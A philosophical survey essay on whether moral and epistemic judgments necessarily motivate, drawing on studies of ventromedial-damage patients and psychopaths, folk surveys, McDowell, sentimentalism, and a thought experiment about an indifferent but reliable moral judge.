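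Roskies had to show that patients like EVR make moral judgments and that these judgments don't motivate them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), such patients typically score high on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning. In these tests, people read about a dilemma, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and a psychologist grades their reasons for their answers.

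The evidence that the patients lack motivation comes from their conduct, what they say about themselves, and their skin responses. When something excites or upsets people, they sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990), in *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically to social stimuli*, found that VM patients had normal bodily responses to a loud noise but abnormal ones to things with a social meaning. They proposed that most people considering a choice relive some of the bodily feelings they had in similar situations. On this account, those feelings warn people when a choice is likely to end badly, and the patients no longer get the warning.

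The response to the noise shows that the patients' sweat glands still work. But skin conductance measures arousal, and people can be motivated without being aroused. Someone who pays her electricity bill because she thinks she ought to probably doesn't sweat more while doing it, and Hume's calm desires would not show up on the recording either. The patients were also responding to what the experimenters presented, not to their own conclusions about what they ought to do. So the recordings are good evidence that the patients lack an emotional response, but only indirect evidence that they lack a motive.

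EVR's conduct is more striking, but his failures aren't specifically moral. He mostly harmed himself, and Damasio and colleagues describe the patients' problem as a defect in decision-making and planning. He doesn't seem listless either, since he went on starting businesses and getting married. This makes it hard to say which of his moral judgments, if any, left him completely unmoved. Smith could also say that EVR is practically irrational, because his judgments about his own interests fail to guide him too, so these patients could at most be counterexamples to simple internalism.

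### Do the patients believe what they say?

Michael Cholbi (2006) defended internalism. He accepted that VM patients understand moral concepts, reason well about moral questions, and aren't motivated by their answers, but he doubted that they have the corresponding moral beliefs. Roskies (2006) answered him point by point in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*.

Cholbi suggested that the patients might be reasoning hypothetically. Someone with no opinion about slavery can still see that if it is wrong to enslave people, it is wrong to sell them. Roskies replied that this can't explain why the patients give the same answer as everyone else to the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To reach that answer, they must accept some unconditional moral claim. Cholbi could say that they only suppose this claim, but he would then have to explain how damage to one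 part of the brain turned their beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

That reply is convincing. Roskies also argued that if the patients understand moral concepts, they have moral knowledge and must therefore have some moral beliefs. This argument is less convincing, because a historian can understand the concept of heresy thoroughly without believing that anything is heretical.

Cholbi next argued that a person's behaviour and feelings can outweigh her words. On his view, a person believes something only if she behaves as people who believe it characteristically do, and VM patients don't behave that way. Roskies asked what "characteristically" means. If it means that everyone with a moral belief is motivated by it, Cholbi has assumed the internalism he is defending. If it means only that most people are, VM patients could be among the exceptions.

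Cholbi also questioned whether VM patients can reliably report their own moral beliefs. He cited experiments by Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues in which the patients had difficulty with stories about a social blunder. Recognising a blunder requires working out how a remark will make somebody feel. Cholbi inferred that the patients can't reliably tell what other people believe about morality, and therefore can't reliably report their own moral beliefs. But the same patients did normally on the standard test of whether a person can tell that somebody else has a false belief, so their difficulty seems to be with emotions. Roskies added that the evidence for the patients' loss of feeling comes partly from their own reports. An internalist who distrusts these reports therefore loses some of the evidence for that loss.

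### What the injury seems to disconnect

Roskies proposes that people need the VM cortex to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them. In a healthy brain, the region also connects moral thinking to the systems that produce emotion and action, and the injury cuts this connection. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of facts and events but remember what happened before their injury, and nobody doubts that they believe those memories.

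This explanation predicts that someone who suffers the injury as a small child will never learn morality properly. Anderson, Damasio, Bechara and colleagues described two such people in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*. Unlike patients who suffered the damage as adults, they reasoned badly about social and moral questions, and their condition resembled psychopathy. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit the idea that feeling matters more for learning moral concepts than for keeping them.

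However, even patients injured as adults don't always judge normally. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, reviewed earlier work in which such patients gave abnormal answers to moral dilemmas. In their own experiment, the patients judged failed attempts to harm someone, including attempted murder, more leniently than other people did. This doesn't refute Roskies, because internalism is a claim about every moral judgment, and the patients still agree with everyone else about selling human beings. But it makes it harder to claim that the patients have lost only their motivation and that their moral judgment is intact.

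Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine defended internalism more conventionally in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. Roskies attributes to them the replies that people like these lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only to report what others think, and that they are motivated after all. The last reply looks the most promising for VM patients. They had decades of ordinary moral life before their injuries, so it is implausible that they never acquired the concepts, but nobody has shown that they have no motivation at all. Kohlberg's tests wouldn't reveal any motivation they had, because the tests ask what a character in a story should do, and most people who answer have no opportunity to help him.

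*Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) offers another explanation, which is that the patients' judgments about what they ought to do are weaker than other people's and so motivate them less. This would also explain why they seem weakly motivated by judgments of many kinds, not just moral ones. Testing it would require measuring how strongly someone holds a moral judgment independently of how much it motivates her, which a yes-or-no questionnaire does not do.

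### Psychopaths and the teacher's permission

Psychopaths look more like the philosophers' amoralist, because they can be fluent and confident and can describe what other people disapprove of. Researchers usually identify them with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, on which an assessor scores a person for traits such as callousness and for impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Koh (2019) warns in *Feeling Good* that "psychopath" has had many meanings and that psychopathy is still not an official diagnosis. Many studies measure psychopathic traits in students or other volunteers, few of whom would count as psychopaths in Hare's sense.

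In 1995 the psychologist R. J. R. Blair gave psychopaths a test that came from research on children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three will say it is all right to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but not to pull someone's hair, even with the teacher's permission. They treat the first rule as a convention and the second as something no authority can change. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Blair's participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having a psychopathic disorder. The sample was very small, and the psychopaths failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule.

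The psychopaths failed in an unexpected way, though. They tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it, rather than that hair-pulling would be fine with permission. The usual explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy and so don't see a victim's suffering as a reason that holds regardless of what the teacher says. This would explain why somebody might treat the rule against hair-pulling as a mere convention, but it doesn't explain very well why he would be so strict about talking in class. A simpler possibility is that people in a secure hospital want to appear reformed, and condemning everything seems the safest way to do it.

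Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave a version of the test to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, and to healthy people outside prison. Participants had to sort the acts into moral and conventional wrongs, so they could no longer make a good impression by calling everything equally wrong. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, as did intelligence. This is much better evidence than Blair's about whether psychopaths can tell the two kinds of wrong apart, because the sample was larger and the participants had less reason to pretend.

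Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, to delinquents who weren't psychopaths, and to healthy people of the same age and sex. In each dilemma, harming one person would save several. All three groups were less willing to permit the harm if it involved physical contact with the victim, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers was the same as the other groups'. Cima and colleagues concluded that emotion is not causally necessary for judging such dilemmas, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

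The conclusion that psychopaths know right from wrong follows more easily than the conclusion that they don't care. The dilemmas measured what people judged permissible, and that psychopaths don't care is inferred from how they generally behave. It is also doubtful that the answers show knowledge of right and wrong, since philosophers disagree about many such dilemmas. The answers show only that the psychopaths' judgments resembled other people's.

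### Why the results don't agree

Later research doesn't fully support either the view that psychopaths can't make moral distinctions or the view that they make them perfectly well. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgments. This could mean that all psychopaths differ slightly from other people, or that different parts of the condition have opposite effects. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found some evidence for the second explanation. Different components of Hare's checklist predicted opposite decisions in dilemmas, so two people with the same total score might answer quite differently.

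The results also depend on which questions are asked. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test a person's grasp of abstract principles, which she could apply without any feeling for the victim. When volunteers from the community judged acts that cause emotional distress, those with more psychopathic traits judged differently. The choice of questions could plausibly explain the normal results in other studies. Everybody hears that killing is wrong, but fewer people hear a rule about how far they may frighten someone, so a person who doesn't respond to fear in others has less to guide her judgment.

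### What a correct answer shows

If a psychopath gets every question right, an internalist can say that he is reporting other people's opinions, as in Hare's inverted-commas use of moral words. The sorting task that Aharoni and colleagues used made it harder to pretend, but it is open to this reply in a way that Blair's test was not. Its correct answers depend on how people ordinarily classify the acts, so a psychopath could work them out without judging any of the acts to be wrong.

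*Beyond Trolleyology* describes an experiment in which American volunteers read a series of dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with psychopathic traits gave unusual answers only because they misunderstood social standards, those traits should have made about the same difference to both sets of answers. The results suggested that they differ from other people partly in what they think society accepts and partly in what they accept themselves. That goes against the simple picture of someone who shares everybody's moral views and merely ignores them. But the participants were online volunteers, and the experiment did not measure what motivated them.

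Another study comes closer to separating judgment from motivation. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students considered dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person to save others. Psychopathic traits affected whether they said they would do it, but not whether they said it was acceptable. An externalist would expect this if some people's choices depend less than others' on their moral views. But it isn't a case of amoralism, because the students were predicting their own behaviour in situations they will almost certainly never face, and somebody who says he would do what he thinks unacceptable may still feel some reluctance.

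What psychopaths say can't always be trusted, either. *What can philosophers learn from psychopathy?* notes that their verbal reports often don't match their actions or bodily reactions. Some may be lying about their concern for others, and some may think they have such concern because they don't know what it is. Milevski cites an experiment on metaphors in which psychopaths recognized that a man running from a monster and a man surfing on a big wave were both emotional images, but rated both as positive. If they misunderstand "good" and "bad" in a similar way, their correct answers about right and wrong may not show that they understand morality. This is suggestive, but confusing fear with excitement differs from failing to understand that murder is wrong.

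Victor Kumar proposed a way to resolve this dispute in *Psychopathy and internalism* (2016). He observed that each side seems to apply its own theory to decide whether psychopaths make moral judgments. If moral judgment is a natural kind, like a chemical substance or a disease, researchers can instead look for its typical features and see how many of them psychopaths have. Kumar concluded that psychopaths have some capacity for moral judgment, but an impaired one, and so are not counterexamples to internalism. But he didn't think this helped internalists much, because internalism can't explain why psychopaths have the moral deficits they do.

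Kumar's conclusion fits the mixed results better than either of the simpler conclusions. But it depends on which features he counts as typical, and an internalist could insist that motivation is essential. Still, the evidence makes it unwise to use psychopaths as a clear example of people who judge perfectly but don't care.

### Asking people who aren't philosophers

Internalists usually say the amoralist is impossible because of what "moral judgment" means, so some researchers have asked ordinary speakers about such cases. Shaun Nichols (2002) told students about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has no emotional reaction to hurting people. John has killed for money, and he says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and nearly 85 per cent said he does.

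Nichols also described Bill, a mathematician who likewise feels nothing about hurting people but never does it, because he considers it irrational. Most students said that Bill does not really understand that hurting people is wrong, although they credited John, the killer, with that understanding. They may have been responding to what each character said about himself, since John says outright that he knows it is wrong, while Bill talks only about rationality.

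Björnsson and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2015 and got quite different answers. They also thought the question was a poor test of internalism, because saying that someone understands that hurting people is wrong may mean only that he is familiar with the idea. People were more willing to say that an unmotivated person understood this than that he believed it. When the researchers asked about belief and tried to remove other sources of confusion, a majority of participants seemed to have some internalist conception of moral belief. The results were compatible with nearly everyone having one.

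In 2013, by contrast, Strandberg and Björklund's survey had found surprisingly little support for the best-known versions of internalism. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because someone can be an internalist in the broad sense, holding that moral belief has some necessary connection to motivation, while rejecting the particular connection that simple internalism requires. A person who accepts that depression can remove the motivation might well answer that way.

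The details of a story can also change what people infer from it. In a small, unpublished survey, students in an introductory philosophy class read about Frank, who insists that his friends are wrong to smoke marijuana but feels no anger or disgust when they do it and no shame when he smokes it himself. The students had to choose between saying that Frank believes smoking marijuana is acceptable and saying that he believes it is wrong but doesn't feel bad about it. About 90 per cent chose the first answer. The forced choice and the difference in stories may explain why these students appear much stricter than Nichols's about what counts as a moral judgment. Many people who smoke marijuana do think it acceptable, but it is harder to believe that a killer thinks killing is acceptable when he has just said that he knows it isn't. The survey also asked about feelings, not directly about motivation.

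Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri suggested in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation* (2017) that people use "believe" in two ways. In a thin sense, a person believes something if she has it stored in her mind as true. In a thick sense, she must also be committed to it, for example by caring about it or being ready to act on it. They presented evidence that people ascribe thin moral beliefs to unmotivated agents but are less willing to ascribe thick ones. If so, ordinary speakers can agree with the externalist when they use the thin sense and with the internalist when they use the thick sense. This would explain why small changes in wording affect survey answers so much. It would also mean that no survey could show which side has the ordinary concept, because people have both.

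### What evidence can test

Brain scans, interviews and questionnaires provide evidence about actual people, whereas internalism claims that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. One real amoralist would refute simple internalism, but finding a thousand people who were motivated by all their moral judgments wouldn't show that the connection is necessary.

Milevski's point that a slight motivation is hard to rule out in depression also applies to healthy people. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, considers students who read Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give to famine relief. Many say they are convinced, but hardly any give, although they could do it on their phones after class. Sackris thinks it is nearly impossible to tell whether they had some slight motivation that never led them to act.

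This protects internalism from refutation, but it also removes much of its empirical support. If the students' inaction is no evidence that they lack motivation, then the theory's success in their case can't be evidence for it. Sackris suggests that philosophers may be wrong to expect all moral judgments to be alike. Some, such as the judgment that one must save a child drowning nearby, may motivate almost everyone, while others may have no such connection to motivation. That would fit the students, who would go to some trouble to return a classmate's lost textbook. It would also mean that simple internalism is false.

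Surveys are even less direct evidence. At best they show how people apply a concept, which sometimes reflects what usually happens. Someone who denies that Frank thinks marijuana is wrong may be treating his lack of shame as evidence about his opinion. To test whether she thinks it is impossible to hold that opinion without feeling shame, researchers would have to tell her that Frank does hold it and see whether she could make sense of the story. Even then, a concept can be inaccurate, as the concept of pain was if it implied that all pain is unpleasant.

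To settle whether actual people can make moral judgments without being motivated by them, we would need a patient who understands moral words, means what she says, and has no other disorder that might explain her indifference. Neither group in these studies fits that description. VM patients mismanage their own lives as well as their duties, and psychopaths tend to be impulsive and unreliable in reporting what they think. A prudent, truthful person who was unmoved only by her moral judgments would be much better evidence, but she would have little reason to see a doctor, so studies of patients would be unlikely to include her.

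## Whether an indifferent judge could reliably be right

An amoralist would refute simple internalism even if most of her moral judgments were wrong. But people who ask whether someone highly intelligent could be indifferent to morality usually imagine a person who gets the answers right, even in situations nobody has faced before. That person might be impossible even if other amoralists are possible. Perhaps we notice what matters in an unfamiliar situation only because we care about the people in it.

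### Seeing what a situation requires

McDowell's argument in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) lends some support to this view. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation calls for it, because she is aware that it does. McDowell therefore considers her kindness a sort of perception and a form of knowledge.

1. A virtuous person reliably knows what to do, even in new situations.
2. No set of rules captures what she knows. However subtle the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong.
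3. So her knowledge consists in seeing which fact about a situation to act on.
4. Seeing a fact in this way already includes being motivated by it.
5. So nobody could see a situation exactly as she does and be indifferent.

Step 2 may seem to make moral judgment arbitrary, because we tend to think that a person is consistent only if she follows a rule. McDowell replies with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, convinced that he is doing the same as before. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic we rely on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. Children learn moral words from a few examples and some talk about them, and then apply the words to new cases. He thinks it is less mysterious to say that the examples sharpen the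 children's sense of what is similar than to say that the children guess a formula nobody can state.

The argument for step 4 concerns a woman who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. A Humean would explain her action by her belief that her friend is in trouble and her desire to help her friends. McDowell points out that this belief and desire would explain comforting the friend equally well even if she had thought she ought to go to the party. To explain why she acted on this concern and not another, we need her whole conception of how to live. But we can't write that down either, and we understand it only by understanding how she sees particular situations. So McDowell denies that we can divide her view of the situation into a neutral belief and a separate desire.

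Even if he is right that we can't describe her desire without mentioning how she sees things, it doesn't follow that she needs the desire to see them that way. A chef wants her sauces to be well balanced, and perhaps only someone with a trained palate could understand exactly what she wants. If she lost her appetite, she might still taste that a sauce needed lemon.

McDowell could answer that seeing a fact as the one to act on involves more than identifying it. When a brave person sees that someone needs rescuing, the danger gives her no reason at all to stay away, so she doesn't weigh it against the need for rescue. An indifferent person doesn't see the situation like that, so she isn't virtuous. But to reach the right verdict, she only needs to know which fact a virtuous person would act on, and McDowell doesn't rule out that she could know this. In a footnote, he allows that someone can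 appreciate a way of thinking from outside if it is close enough to her own. The indifferent person's reliability may therefore depend on how much she has in common with people who care.

McDowell also applied Wittgenstein's example to "thick" concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which both describe and evaluate. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell's opponents think the description can be separated from the evaluation, so that someone could master the concept without evaluating anything. McDowell thinks this is untenable. If cruel acts have nothing in common that we could describe in neutral terms, an outsider who memorised a list of them would not know what to add next. But pieces of furniture may have nothing in common that we could describe without the idea of furniture, and people who don't care about furniture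 still recognise new kinds of chair. The lack of a neutral description makes a concept hard to learn from a list, but it doesn't show that only people who care can learn it.

### What feelings might contribute

In *Seeing and Caring* (1995), Margaret Little distinguishes two claims that are easily confused. The first is that caring about people makes us reliably aware of morally important details. She calls this role pivotal but contingent, so something else could in principle make us aware of them. For example, a nurse who dislikes her patients may notice that one of them is in pain because she takes pride in being observant. The second claim is that nobody could understand moral concepts autonomously without having various emotions and motives. This counts much more strongly against the possibility that an indifferent judge could reliably be right.

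Little's claims are close to sentimentalism, the family of views that give emotions and desires a leading role in morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes several versions, which are logically independent and imply very different things about the indifferent judge.

Some sentimentalists think that moral judgments consist at least partly of emotional responses. Prinz infers this from how people's emotions and moral judgments go together. If he is right, someone without emotions makes no moral judgments at all. But an amoralist, who lacks moral motivation, may still have feelings. People cry at films about refugees without being inclined to help any. Prinz's view implies that an amoralist can't make moral judgments only if the emotions in question always motivate, which is more plausible for anger and guilt than for mild disapproval. Even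 someone who makes no moral judgments in Prinz's sense might still answer moral questions correctly.

Other sentimentalists claim only that emotions explain the moral judgments people make. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that most moral judgments come from quick, automatic feelings, and that people usually reason afterwards to defend them. In some of his studies, people condemned harmless incest between siblings but couldn't say why. Daniel Jacobson objected that they did give reasons that Haidt did not count, such as that incest is unnatural. They may also have been responding to a real risk of emotional harm that they couldn't immediately put into words. Haidt's evidence also concerns how people usually judge, so it doesn't rule out that someone without these feelings could judge reliably in another way.

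A third group holds that moral facts depend on our responses, much as whether food is disgusting depends on how people react to it. This helps the indifferent judge, because she can study other people's reactions. On Hume's account, we approve of a character trait when thinking about it pleases us apart from our own interests. He saw that our sympathy favours people close to us, and thought we correct for this by considering how the trait tends to affect those around the person who has it. Someone who felt no pleasure could still work out those effects. Adam Smith appealed instead to what an impartial and well-informed spectator would feel, which an indifferent judge could try to predict.

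Some sentimentalists say that feelings ultimately justify moral judgments. They can argue that every moral conclusion needs a premise that some sentiment supports, and that the indifferent judge, who has no such sentiments, can't justify any moral conclusion by herself. This may be true, but she could take her premises from people who have the right feelings, just as most of us rely on astronomers to justify our beliefs about distant galaxies.

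### Three ways to judge a broken promise

Suppose Nora promised her friend Tom to burn his diaries unread when he died. Tom has now died, and his daughter is seriously ill. Her doctors need to know about an illness Tom had as a young man, and he probably described it in the diaries. Nora asks Ines, who is clever, honest and completely indifferent to morality, what she ought to do. Suppose the right answer is to look for the medical information and read as little else as possible.

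Ines might start from a principle, such as that one may break a promise if keeping it would seriously harm someone and the person it was made to would have agreed. The daughter's health is at risk and Tom loved her, so Ines tells Nora to open the diaries. But the principle covers only whether Nora may break the promise, and leaves out that Tom's privacy still matters once she has a good reason to break it. Ines can add a clause about privacy, but the new principle may leave out something that matters in another case. She also has to decide whether Tom would have agreed, and he might have wanted both to help his daughter and to keep his secrets. McDowell notes that even when we find a general formula, there are hard cases in applying its terms.

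Ines could instead rely on what she has learned about how people react to broken promises. They forgive someone who misses lunch to take a child to hospital, and they resent someone who repeats a secret. Nora's case resembles both, and Ines has to decide which resemblance matters. She may also have learned the wrong pattern. In every case she knows of, somebody minded when the promise was broken. Tom can't mind, so she may conclude that promises to the dead don't count. Like the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000, she would be continuing in a way that fits every earlier example. Even correct predictions of people's reactions could mislead her, because people may sympathise with the daughter, whom they can see, and forget about Tom.

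Finally, Ines could ask a hospice nurse whom many families have consulted about such things, and repeat the nurse's answer. This may be her best chance of being right about Nora, but it depends on her choosing a good adviser. In her chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), Alison Hills points out that there is no recognised qualification for moral expertise, and that people disagree about who has it. But she thinks it isn't very hard to find someone with better judgment than one's own about a particular issue. A greater difficulty arises if Tom's grandson later asks to read the diaries because he is curious about the family. Ines can't get an answer for him from the nurse's verdict about the daughter, so she has to ask again.

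People who care can make these mistakes too, since they also rely on principles, other people's reactions and advice, as Nora does. But Nora also feels uneasy. She imagines how embarrassed Tom would have been and hesitates before opening the first diary, whereas Ines has to remember to ask whether anyone would have been embarrassed. That gives Nora an advantage, though her pity for the daughter could just as easily make her forget about Tom. Ines can also combine the methods by asking the nurse for her reasons, turning them into a principle and testing it on other cases. An intelligent person who did this could become quite reliable, but she would depend heavily on good advisers and enough time.

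### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

When Ines repeats the nurse's verdict, she may know what Nora ought to do without understanding why. On Hills's definition, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. Hills describes a shopkeeper who gives the right change because someone he trusts told him it was right. All his customers are local, so he supposes the reason is that cheating local people is wrong. He knows what to do in his own shop, but he would probably make the wrong choice with a stranger.

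A reliable judge needs the ability to handle similar cases in new situations, so it matters whether that ability requires motivation. Nothing in Hills's definition requires it. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), Hills takes no side on whether moral beliefs can cause action without a desire. She adds that a virtuous person responds to moral reasons through feelings and desires as well as judgment, which suggests that someone could respond well in her judgments alone. Ines would understand these cases in Hills's sense if she could explain why the daughter's request justifies looking in the diaries and the grandson's doesn't, and could do as well with other variations.

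Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that this conception is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks Hills can't account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone whose friend has read her diary probably understands something about Nora's promise that an outsider would miss. But a person can have had an experience like that and no longer be motivated. Stocker's politician, who no longer cares about strangers, can still remember what he saw when he cared about them.

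Hills's main reason for seeking moral understanding also has little force for Ines. Hills thinks we need it to do the right thing for the right reasons, which Ines has no wish to do. Hills (2013), *Moral Testimony*, surveys explanations of why it might be wrong to trust other people's moral opinions. Ines would be unreliable if some of these were true, for instance if there were no moral knowledge or if one person couldn't pass it on to another. Other explanations are that trusting people's opinions is bad for one's character, or that one should try to understand for oneself. These could be true even if Ines were right every time she deferred.

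Deference is most dangerous when the people one trusts are wrong. If Ines had lived among people who approved of slavery, her principles, observations and advisers would probably all have led her to think it acceptable. A person who felt compassion for a slave might have begun to doubt this. Little's claim about autonomous understanding is most persuasive here, because Ines has no feelings to set against everyone else's. She could still notice that slave owners condemned the same treatment when anyone inflicted it on them, and ask what the difference was, though many people who did feel compassion did not ask.

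### Learning moral concepts and continuing to use them

People may need feelings to learn moral concepts but not to go on using them. McDowell explains how a child learns from so few examples by appealing to a common human nature, which presumably includes a child's feelings. Since this explanation is only about learning, someone who learned as other children do and later stopped caring might keep her sense of which cases are similar. There is some evidence for this in the neurological patients injured in adulthood, who reasoned much better about morality than those injured earlier in life, though even they judged attempted murder unusually leniently.

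A comedy writer who has become depressed and finds nothing funny may still know which jokes will work. If she never laughed again, she might still recognise the old kinds of joke but become less sure of new ones. An amoralist who once cared about morality could be in a similar position. She would judge familiar wrongs easily, but she might find a case like Tom's diaries harder as the years went by, unless she kept checking her answers with other people.

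A person who has never cared about morality would have to learn about it in some other way, but she may still have other concerns to draw on. Brink's amoralist is indifferent only to morality and still has plans of his own. He knows what it is like to rely on somebody who doesn't turn up, and he may have secrets that he would hate anyone to read after his death. This gives him some of the affinity that McDowell thinks an outsider needs. He can work out why Tom wanted the promise by imagining that he had asked for it himself, even though he doesn't care whether Nora keeps it. Someone with no concerns at all couldn't do this. She would know only that people tend to object when others read their diaries, and would have little reason to guess that Tom's wishes still matter now that he is dead.

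## Whether epistemic judgments motivate

When Ines decides to rely on the hospice nurse, she concludes that the nurse knows about such cases and that she ought to believe what the nurse tells her. These are epistemic judgments rather than moral ones. Epistemic judgments are about what people know, what the evidence justifies and what someone ought to believe. Ines can agree that Nora ought to protect Tom's privacy without caring whether Nora does. It would be stranger if Ines agreed that she ought to believe the nurse but had no tendency to believe her.

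Epistemic internalism about motivation is the view that epistemic judgments are necessarily connected to inquiry or belief. Epistemologists also use "internalism" for an unrelated view about justification. It isn't obvious what an epistemic judgment would motivate anyone to do. A woman who thinks she ought to give to famine relief can write a cheque, but if she thinks she ought to believe that the earth is billions of years old, she has no particular action to take.

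Boult and Köhler (2020), in *Epistemic Judgment and Motivation*, classify views by what they say epistemic judgments motivate, and in what sense. The judgments might motivate acts of inquiry, such as looking for more evidence, or states such as believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment. In the strict sense, a judgment motivates the way desires and plans produce actions, so we can explain what the person did by saying she intended to do it. In a looser sense, a judgment motivates if it disposes her to respond in a certain way, whether or not she intends to. Even in the looser sense, not every cause counts. A reminder of a traumatic event may make someone shake, but a judgment about what to believe is supposed to affect her differently. Boult and Köhler suggest that the judgment may have to be rationally connected to the response.

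They discuss three views that result from this classification. Epistemic judgments might strictly motivate acts of inquiry, strictly motivate beliefs, or loosely dispose people to believe. Each view would need exceptions for people who are irrational or psychologically abnormal, as internalism about moral judgment does.

### Ending an inquiry

Suppose Poirot's friend Hastings is investigating a murder and comes to think that Poirot knows the butler did it. Hastings will probably stop looking for other suspects. Kappel and Moeller (2014), in *Epistemic Expressivism and the Argument from Motivation*, hold that such judgments motivate by their nature. On their view, anyone who judges that somebody knows something has at least some motivation to stop inquiring into it. Inquiring includes taking another look, checking calculations and wondering about one's own biases. Someone who makes the judgment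 before starting to inquire would presumably have some motivation not to start.

Kappel and Moeller use this claim in an argument for epistemic expressivism, the view that epistemic claims express desire-like states, wholly or in part. In outline:

1. The judgments people express when they say that someone knows something are motivating by their own nature.
2. Motivation requires a desire-like state.
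3. We can't say what such claims mean without mentioning these motivating judgments.
4. So claims about knowledge express desire-like states, at least in part.

The argument resembles the one from internalism and the Humean theory to moral expressivism, and most of the dispute is about step 1. If Hastings thinks Poirot knows that the butler did it, Hastings must also believe that the butler did it, because nobody can know something false. Perhaps people just don't investigate what they already believe. Beddor, in *Moral and Epistemic Evaluations*, compares this with a case where Hastings thinks only that Poirot knows whether the butler did it. Hastings still credits Poirot with knowledge, but he doesn't yet have an answer himself, and we wouldn't necessarily expect him to stop looking for one. This suggests that in the first case his belief about the butler ended the inquiry, and that his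 high opinion of Poirot mattered only because it gave him that belief.

Kappel and Moeller reply that people often keep inquiring into things they believe. In a well-known example, a woman believes that her bank will be open on Saturday but will be in serious trouble if she is wrong. It seems reasonable for her to check, and the natural explanation is that she believes the bank will be open but doesn't know it. If so, belief is not always enough to end an inquiry, and judging that one knows seems to add something.

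But people also check things they know. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon has examined a patient that morning and knows which kidney is diseased, yet she consults the notes before operating. The example isn't decisive, because Kappel and Moeller claim only that the judgment provides some motivation to stop checking, and the fear of removing a healthy kidney could easily outweigh it. It is hard to show that the surgeon has no such motivation, just as it is hard to show that the depressed man lacks even a slight inclination to help.

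Boult and Köhler have a better objection: there is a simpler explanation of why people stop inquiring. Someone looking for her keys stops when she thinks she has found them. She stops because she wanted to find them, and people generally lose their motivation to pursue a goal once they think they have reached it. The thought "here they are" doesn't need to contain a special motive to stop looking. If knowledge is a goal of inquiry, Hastings stops for the same reason. This explanation is externalist, because the desire to find out who did it is separate from the judgment that someone knows.

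The explanation requires only that knowledge be one goal of inquiry among others, and it fits both examples. The woman at the bank wants to know, and thinks she doesn't yet. The surgeon knows, but with so much at stake she wants to be certain. Kappel and Moeller could ask why knowledge is a goal of inquiry, and answer that calling something knowledge expresses a desire-like state. Boult and Köhler mention another answer, from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, who hold that we may treat something as a reason for further action and belief if and only if we know it. That would make knowledge worth seeking whatever the word "know" expresses.

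Epistemic judgments can also concern starting an inquiry. In one of Beddor's examples, the early evidence points to the butler, but Poirot hasn't yet found out where the butler was on the night of the murder. If Poirot thinks that he epistemically ought to find out, we expect him to be at least somewhat disposed to do it, even if laziness or another case stops him. This seems right about Poirot, but he is a detective who wants to solve the case. A hotel guest with no interest in the murder might agree that nobody is entitled to a view until someone has checked the butler's movements, yet not be at all disposed to check them.

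### Being moved to believe

Mitova (2011), in *Epistemic motivation*, holds that making an epistemic judgment is necessarily connected with being moved to believe accordingly. A person is moved, in her sense, if she either tries to comply with the judgment or recognises that she has done something wrong in not trying. Mitova uses this connection to explain her remark, quoted by Boult and Köhler, that a person with real curiosity about something must be moved by some of her own epistemic judgments.

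An externalist could reply to both parts of this proposal. The remark is about curious people, and curiosity already includes wanting to find something out, so this curiosity could be the separate desire that connects their judgments to their beliefs. The definition of being moved also allows for a person who recognises that she has gone wrong and doesn't mind. An externalist would say that she has made a second judgment and that neither motivates her.

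One might also doubt that epistemic judgments have much to do with what people believe. A man who looks out of the window and sees rain believes it is raining without considering whether he ought to. Boult and Köhler reply that people sometimes do make such judgments explicitly, as when a scientist wishes her results had been different but accepts what the evidence supports. They add that background views about what counts as good evidence plausibly guide even beliefs formed by looking. The example of the scientist is convincing, but the second claim is more doubtful, since a small child who sees rain also believes it is raining, and she may have no views about evidence.

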